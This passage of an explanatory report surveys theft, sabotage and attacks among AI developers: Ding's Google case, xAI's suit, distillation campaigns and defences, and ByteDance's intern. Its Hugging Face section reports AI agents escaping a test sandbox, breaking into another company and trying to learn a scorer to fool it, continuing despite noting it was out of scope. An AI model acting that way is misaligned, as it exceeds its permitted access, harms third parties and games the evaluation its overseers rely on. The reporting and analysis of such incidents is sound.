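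This reasoning does not fit the Lonestar case. Cellcom wanted Lonestar's customers, not its technology, because it already had a working network. Customers had few other companies to choose from, so many of those who left Lonestar would end up with Cellcom. The attack was also cheap. At $10,000 a month, the last six months cost about $60,000, while the judge put Lonestar's lost profits over the whole campaign at $3.6 million. If Cellcom had captured even a tenth of those profits, it would have made six times the $60,000, before counting the costs of the lawsuit.

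Sabotage therefore makes more commercial sense when the attacker's product is already good enough and the victim's customers have few alternatives. Leading AI developers meet the first condition but don't really meet the second. A customer who leaves one developer can choose among several others, so the saboteur would take all the risk for a share of the benefit. That would change if the market shrank to two companies. Whether sabotage is worthwhile for a company or a state also depends on factors other than the number of competitors.

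Competitors may also sabotage each other more often than is recorded, because sabotage can pass for an accident. A thief who profits from stolen technology has to use it, and the victim may recognise it, as American Superconductor did when it found its own software in a Sinovel turbine. A victim of sabotage sees only a failure, and complex technology often fails on its own.

If sabotage becomes public less often than theft, the count of known cases could be far off. Suppose seven thefts by competitors become public for every act of sabotage by a competitor. If one theft in ten becomes public but only one act of sabotage in a hundred, then for every 70 thefts there were 100 acts of sabotage. These rates are invented, but a modest number of known cases can't rule them out.

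Only so much sabotage can stay hidden, though. A company's leaders seldom have the skill or access to do the damage themselves, so they need someone like Kaye, who confessed fully after German police got into his phone. Victims also investigate expensive failures, and a saboteur who wants to win a rival's customers has to cause a failure that those customers notice. Sabotage slight enough to look like bad luck is the safest kind, but it is probably also the least useful to a company trying to win business. So theft by competitors is probably still more common than sabotage, but by a smaller margin than the public cases suggest.

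## What is publicly known about theft and break-ins among AI developers?

AI developers have a much shorter public record of attacks than chipmakers or aerospace companies. A jury has convicted one engineer of stealing from Google, a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of theft has failed, and OpenAI's own AI agents have broken into another AI company. OpenAI was also broken into in 2023, but the news didn't report it for more than a year. None of these cases involves the confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished weights.

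### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on the data centres where it trains large models. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he copied internal documents to a personal cloud account. The Justice Department put the total at more than 2,000 pages, but prosecutors also cited 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The 2,000-page figure may cover only the pages that contained trade secrets.

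The documents explained how Google builds and runs an AI supercomputer, including its custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model. Reuters reports that Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia. Such plans are worth most to a company that can have chips made and fill a data centre with them, which Ding could not do alone.

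Around June 2022, while still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Zhisuan proposed to train large AI models, according to Business Today (2026), so it might have become a very small rival of Google.

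Google missed the uploads for more than a year. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded other files to a second personal account while in China. Ding told a company investigator that the files were evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month he downloaded the documents from the original uploads to his own computer and resigned. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history and found those uploads.

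Google reported the theft and testified at the trial, according to The Next Web. Its logs already contained the evidence, but nobody had a strong reason to search them until Ding's other job became known. An engineer who took the same documents without starting a company might have escaped notice.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Prosecutors had sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. The jury deliberated for three hours after an 11-day trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

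Prosecutors relied largely on Ding's plans for Zhisuan to link him to the Chinese government. He had cited China's national AI policies to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help the country reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two government-controlled bodies develop a supercomputer and custom chips.

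Judge Vince Chhabria thought that much of this evidence dated from too long after the theft. The theft that prosecutors had presented to the jury ended in April 2023, but the signs that Ding wanted to work with government bodies dated from September onwards. They did not necessarily show that he had a government customer in mind when he stole the documents.

At a hearing in June, prosecutors responded that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with government bodies from as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the documents to his own computer in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime. The download came after the evidence of his government plans, so counting it would have solved the timing problem. But Chhabria said that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft, and that they could not change their case after the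 verdict.

On 29 June Chhabria refused to grant Ding an acquittal or a new trial, but postponed a decision on whether prosecutors had proved intent to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were part of the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it.

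The ruling depended partly on how prosecutors argued the case, which makes it weaker evidence about Ding's plans. It doesn't rule out that a Chinese state body would eventually have benefited, but it overturned the only verdict that had connected the theft with the state.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today gives the fine as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's prison term is about a tenth of what Chen Li-ming received in Taiwan for taking TSMC's secrets, and shorter than the 18 months Levandowski received in the Waymo case.

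Ding was appealing his remaining convictions when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in his business network in October (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). As with Fujian Jinhua, the government did not need a court verdict to impose the sanctions, and they don't restore the espionage convictions.

Many accounts published before August describe the case as proven espionage. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports the verdict on all 14 counts, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Justice Department called it the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China. Both were right about the verdict when they appeared, but citing them now without the August ruling overstates the evidence that China's government is behind thefts from AI developers.

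### xAI's case against OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher who intended to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its AI platform, Grok, to take to OpenAI. A month later, xAI filed a separate suit against OpenAI, alleging that it had poached xAI's employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code.

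Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had shown that eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, failed to get them, and filed a new version in March. Some of the new allegations concerned how OpenAI had recruited Li. It had asked about past projects and considered where Li would fit best, which xAI presented as an effort to obtain its secrets. Lin thought these were "routine" parts of hiring. On 15 June she dismissed the suit again, this time without letting xAI amend it. If such questions were enough, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire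 about a candidate's past work", as Bloomberg Law reports.

A fact connecting OpenAI to a theft, such as a recruiter's message requesting source code, was missing. A list of people who changed jobs was not enough, especially in an industry where researchers often move between the same few companies.

This is difficult for victims, because a claimant can normally demand a rival's internal documents only after a judge allows the suit to proceed. A company that benefited from theft could therefore escape liability because its victim could not find enough evidence from outside the company.

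The alternative also has serious drawbacks. If eight departures were enough to start a search, any developer that lost a research team could send its lawyers through a competitor's code and messages. Some would sue just to get that access, or to scare their own staff out of leaving. Lin's rule is probably better for an industry where people change companies so often, though it gives little protection against a recruiter who asks innocent-sounding questions and listens carefully to the answers.

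Like other early dismissals, Lin's ruling did not determine what happened. It also did not settle the suit against Li. An employee can be liable for taking secrets even if the new employer never asked for or saw them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from one another, but agents found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

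The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched did not take part.

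An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

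On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models were looking for solutions to the test, but METR later concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but then expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

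In its August account, OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a main cause of the attack, but agrees that many agents kept attacking because of the scorer. Both explanations can be true, since the hundreds of agents may have had different reasons. OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents expected, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that gave up on such a task would have done no harm, but these agents were allowed a great deal of computing and rarely gave up.

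METR is unusually frank about the limits of its findings. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which were so long that "often-unreliable" AI agents did much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also says that, in wording the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but the report is not an audit of OpenAI's conduct and does not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

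Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and announced this the next day.

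### An attack that nobody is known to have ordered

The Hugging Face break-in meets the definition of an attack used earlier. It was unauthorized, it took private data and credentials, and the agents did not enter the wrong system by accident. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and continued anyway. The models belonged to OpenAI and ran on its computers, and the victim was another AI company. People would readily call it an attack if an OpenAI employee had done the same thing at work.

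The incident is a poor example of commercial rivalry, however. OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, and the two companies mostly do different things. The agents were looking for help with a test, not research secrets or customer lists. They also used accounts on four other online services and broke into OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI would be unlikely to target if it were planning to harm a competitor.

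People at OpenAI decided to give the agents an offensive task, reduce the safeguards and let them keep trying for a long time, and these decisions led to the attack. But there is no evidence that anyone chose Hugging Face or wanted the agents to leave the test environment, and OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" about actions "that no human directed". Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. A hidden order to attack Hugging Face is still unlikely, because the agents doubted whether the attack was within scope and would have had less reason to if they had been ordered to carry it out.

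METR could read the agents' reasoning as they joined the attack, which is better evidence of intent than courts usually have about human thieves. Chhabria, for example, had to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September. Future cases may be less clear if agents write down less of their reasoning or learn to disguise it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which makes it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that it misled the public about safety. This legal theory doesn't depend on anyone having ordered the hack. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone,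 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account partly supports this. An internal team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI therefore had signs that agents could escape their restrictions. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should also have expected them to break into another company, and no court has ruled on that question.

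Some public statements have confused the facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says the model was for internal use only. The difference matters for prevention because checks that apply only before a public release would have come too late.

Similar behaviour has been reported at companies other than OpenAI. According to METR, as reported by The Decoder, Anthropic had disclosed that agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These incidents show how an attack on another developer could begin, but escaping a test environment is not itself such an attack.

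### The intrusion OpenAI did not announce

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but made no public announcement, because no customer or partner information had been stolen. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not tell the FBI.

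Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later left OpenAI, argued that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI disagreed and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined. Nobody has publicly identified the hacker or shown that a rival received the material.

The hacker who broke into OpenAI took research information without accessing any model's weights, a type of theft that RAND's later work describes as a risk. The break-in also shows how easily public counts can miss a theft, since OpenAI told its whole staff about it but avoided publicity for over a year.

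### Who decided to attack?

The cases can be sorted by the four kinds of attacker set out at the start. This count excludes disputes over distillation and breaches through contractors, which raise separate questions.

| Kind of attacker | Closest public case | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company's leaders | xAI's claim against OpenAI | Allegation; judge dismissed it twice |
| An employee acting alone | Ding at Google | Theft convictions; Ding is appealing |
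| An employee acting alone | Li at xAI | Allegation, including xAI's report of an admission |
| A state | Ding's alleged effort to help China | Jury convicted; judge acquitted |
| An AI agent without orders | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI admits its agents did it |

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI fits none of these, since the hacker was apparently an outsider and no one is known to have benefited. The Fireworks breach that investigators blamed on a criminal group doesn't fit either.

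There is no publicly confirmed case of the leaders of one established AI developer ordering an attack on another. Ding could be called an exception in a narrow sense, because he was running Zhisuan, a would-be rival to Google, during the last months of his uploads. But he began the uploads before founding the company and used access that Google had given him as an employee. Even if he counts as a corporate attacker, his case is very weak evidence of how the executives of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic are likely to behave.

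These cases also include no proven state-backed theft from an AI developer, but this gap should be read differently from the lack of proven theft by AI company leaders. The cases of Xu and of Su's group show that states do target leading technology companies, and AI developers hold the sort of technology that governments want. The lack of a proven case probably reflects how hard such operations are to detect and to attribute to a government. Company leaders have also stolen in other industries, as at Hytera, but AI developers have less precedent for fearing this from their rivals, and company leaders have more to lose than governments do.

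Developers have competed fiercely over large language models only since about the end of 2022, and corporate theft can take years to come fully to light, as it did at Boeing. If an AI developer's executives had ordered a similar theft in 2024, it could easily still be secret.

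## Is copying a model through its public interface an attack?

Anyone with an account can question a leading AI model, and a company that saves enough of the answers can use them to train its own model. This practice, called distillation, needs no break-in and does not give the copier the original model's weights. US developers and agencies call it an attack when Chinese companies do it on a large scale, while China's government calls it normal practice. Much of the disagreement arises because the US side is talking about how the copiers got access, while the Chinese side is talking about the technique.

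### Teachers and students

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to every possible output, which carry more information than the right answer alone. According to the legal research group LawAI, the term now also covers collecting a model's written answers as training examples and having a strong model grade a weaker one's work during training.

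Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer it. This reasoning is especially useful for training a copy because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. Many US developers therefore hide it, or show customers only a summary.

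### What makes a campaign contested

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers has therefore usually breached the terms of use, bypassed the regional limits and opened accounts under false names. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats breaching a developer's terms as a common feature of "adversarial" distillation.

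CNAS reserves that label for copying that benefits a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. This definition would exclude a US developer that opened thousands of false accounts to copy another US developer's model, although the victim would lose just as much.

US trade secret law is hard to apply to this kind of copying. Its list of improper means includes misrepresentation, which could cover using a false account, but excludes reverse engineering, which is close to what a copier does with the answers. The answers are also hard to call secret when the developer sells them to the public. A model's hidden reasoning is easier to call secret because the developer works to conceal it. AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output and that distillation is not theft of intellectual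 property.

A company that buys a model's answers under its own name and trains on them against the seller's terms has broken a contract, which is a weak basis for calling it an attacker. Using thousands of false identities to extract reasoning that the seller withholds, however, meets the definition of an attack used earlier.

### What the developers allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by SCSP, another US think tank, brings the two disclosures together.

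| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | When | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed February 2026 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed February 2026 | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed February 2026 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

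The Alibaba figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 for each of the almost 25,000 accounts. A busy programmer might make that many. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as huge numbers of near-identical requests aimed at the same skill.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

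These figures are allegations, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified them. They could be too low because Anthropic can count only what it detects. They could also be too high, since the resellers that supply access mix copying with other customers' requests, and some developers' staff may have wanted help with their work. US agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude's coding tool for its own software development, which would breach the regional limits but would not be distillation.

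Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillation is one of the report's seven areas of misuse and the only one with a case involving Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, which began in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses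 top Chinese lab of distilling models*, describes the accusation as one against Moonshot itself.

These cases come closer than any in the previous section to established developers acting against a rival, but it is unclear who made the decisions. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Senior staff can make decisions for a company that a few curious researchers cannot. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the DeepSeek activity was probably the work of a small team that most of the company's model builders knew nothing about.

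### Does the US advisory hold up?

The US government made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

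The agencies also claimed that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. Their allegation against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. They allege that DeepSeek copied twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve US models came out after that. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

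DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. That would explain some of the list, but the advisory describes R1 as released in early 2025 and doesn't mention updates. The original R1 and V3 cannot have been trained on the output of models that did not yet exist, though they could have been trained on the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list and came out earlier.

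The list for Moonshot has a different weakness. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. Developers can train on its outputs without using false accounts or evading regional limits, so including it suggests that the agencies did not carefully separate lawful distillation from the contested kind.

Errors like these make the advisory poor support for its strongest claim, that copying is the core of how six quite different companies build models. The campaigns may still be real. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar activity based on their own records, and the agencies may hold secret evidence.

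### The replies from China

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that the ministry accused the US of a "clear double standard" and promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had claimed that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

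The ministry is right about the technique, and the agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful. But its reply does not address the fake accounts. Many leading Chinese models have openly published weights, so a US company can usually distil them without pretending to be someone else. The charge of a double standard would hold only if US companies were using deception to reach Chinese models that their owners had closed to them, and the ministry gave no example of this.

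A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had already answered a similar accusation in July, when the White House alleged that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. According to Shen, Xian replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

This is a good argument against the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable 5. But developers train large models in stages, and two weeks could be long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in a last round of refinement. The agencies repeated the accusation in September, alleging that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable 5 data, but did not explain how Moonshot had used it in the time available.

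### How much does copying contribute?

Lambert judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next major model, and that Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. The volumes support that distinction. According to CNAS, Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1.

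CNAS argues that even if the three companies had divided the copied material between them, each share would exceed R1's examples by orders of magnitude. That is roughly true of MiniMax's share, but the shares were very unequal. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's examples alone contain.

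Volume is also only a rough measure of value. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert points out that a developer might use another company's model at one early stage, for example to produce data for a small tool that then helps prepare the real training data. It is then hard to tell how much the other company's model contributed to the final one.

A proper test of how much copying helps would require training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. Benchmark results are inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well at science and coding, perhaps because these skills are easier to copy, or because developers with limited chips focus on the skills that customers pay for.

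CNAS nevertheless thinks that copying matters a lot, because capable companies in a fierce market would be unlikely to invest so much in it if it didn't work. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese developers to end their "reliance on shortcuts". These are reasonable grounds for thinking that copying helps, but they give little indication of how much.

The timing of Chinese progress doesn't fit well with the claim that copying is at its core. On an Epoch AI index of more than 50 benchmarks, which SCSP uses, the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the catching up came before the copying they describe, and the gap widened during the first year of it. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed,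 and the gap might have grown more without the campaigns. SCSP cautions that the figures can't separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese engineering.

Distillation probably helps MiniMax more than DeepSeek, and improves particular skills, such as coding, more than it improves a model as a whole.

### What Anthropic's defences achieved

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure applies more to Claude's reasoning than to its answers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company said the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower".

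*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an experiment that led Anthropic to concentrate on reasoning. One student model was trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the second scored 71.8 percent, failing about 44 percent more tasks than the first. The second student still did well, but without its score before training, the experiment does not show how much it gained from Claude.

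To guard against copying, Anthropic restricts what customers can do with Claude's earlier reasoning, uses automated classifiers to detect and block attempts to extract that reasoning, and makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive by tightening limits and charging for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

These defences also burden honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million innocent ones. Customers have had to pay for these requests since 24 September. Some developers also had to update their software.

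Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens that copiers would have paid for, but it did not publish a figure. Because copiers are paying customers, a developer that cares mainly about short-term sales has a reason to leave them alone. Anthropic also warned that copiers can move to less protected models, so a company that blocks them may just lead them to copy a competitor's model instead.

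Outsiders cannot easily check the claimed reduction. Anthropic measured its own defences using its own detection, so it could not distinguish a copier who had given up from one who had found a route it cannot see. The reduction is still probably too large to be only measurement error. But it covers only the reasoning, and copiers can keep collecting ordinary answers for as long as they can open accounts.

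OpenAI has done something similar. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures come from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

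O'Shei, a software writer, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it. An AI agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a user who can't see it may notice only after the agent has done something destructive. Investigators relied on agents' reasoning to work out what had happened in the break-in at Hugging Face, so losing access to it is a serious drawback.

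Hiding the reasoning may also protect less than these figures imply. According to Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, researchers usually test a defence straight after the student has copied the teacher, whereas a real copier would go on training the student. In their experiments, some defences that had looked effective failed after further training. Data that anyone can easily get from current models produced gains equal to those from the full hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, students that had seen the exact reasoning stayed ahead even after some further training of this kind, but OpenAI describes that training as lightweight. A well-funded copier would do far more.

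### Should a developer alter the answers it gives to copiers?

The US agencies also advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the copying is less useful. This is more aggressive than blocking them. It works only if the customer doesn't notice, whereas a blocked customer knows that something has happened. It comes close to one developer deliberately making another's model worse.

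Researchers have shown that, in principle, a developer can make a model's reasoning less useful for training a copy. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues adjusted how a model chooses its words so that other models trained on its reasoning learned much less, while the original stayed useful. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues investigated rewriting the reasoning for the same purpose, and to embed a hidden mark that could later show that another model had trained on it.

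There is a fair moral case for giving copiers altered answers. The developer changes only its own product, and the copier obtained the answers by deception and chose to train on them. Altered answers can also waste weeks of the copier's time and computing, whereas a copier that is blocked learns straight away which accounts have failed. The US took a similar approach in the Farewell affair, when it reportedly let the KGB obtain flawed technology.

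The practical case for technical defences against copying is weaker. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared defences that change a model's output and found most of them, including paraphrasing and poisoning, surprisingly ineffective even against unsophisticated copiers. *The Distillation Game* tested leading defences against student models that adapt by concentrating on the most useful examples. These students recovered much more of the teacher's ability than ordinary tests had suggested. The agencies themselves report that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

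Mistakes would also do more harm than they do with blocking. A programmer whom the classifier wrongly blocks can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives subtly worse code may use it, and the developer will probably never hear about it. If customers learned that the developer secretly gives some people worse answers, even those it had never suspected would have reason to doubt every odd result.

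The damage could also spread beyond the copier. Companies around the world build on openly published Chinese models, and nearly 200 US start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to them, according to Chen and Li. If an altered answer introduced a fault into one of those models, the companies building on it would inherit the fault. Chinese developers also have many foreign customers and could retaliate by altering the answers they give them.

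How close this comes to sabotage depends on what the developer changes. A hidden mark leaves the answer as useful as before and could provide the proof of copying that the public accusations lack. Making the reasoning less instructive denies the copier a benefit it was never entitled to. Planting false facts or faulty code is an attempt to damage the rival's model, even though the rival collected the material itself. It would be hard to defend when the only evidence against a customer is a suspicious pattern of requests. The phrase "subtly alter" could cover all three, and the agencies' summary of their advice does not distinguish between them.

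## Could a rival spoil a training run or a finished model?

Altered answers can harm only a developer that chooses to train on them. To damage any other rival's model, an attacker needs access to the training run, its data or the finished weights. The best-documented case is from 2024, when an intern at ByteDance interfered with model training. There is no sign in the published accounts that a rival was involved.

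### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University graduate student who was an intern in its commercial products and technology department. In an internal notice that November, the company said he had written and altered code to attack a research team's training jobs in June and July. It said he did this because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The company also reported him to his university and two anti-fraud business alliances, as Xu (2024) writes in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*.

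In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the attack involved more than 8,000 processors and cost ByteDance millions of dollars. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that the company called this "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects or its large models. Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) nevertheless states $10 million in damage as fact in its headline, although the article itself reports what ByteDance said.

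ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024. TechNode reported that legal experts thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing. If they are right, ByteDance put its direct losses at about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million.

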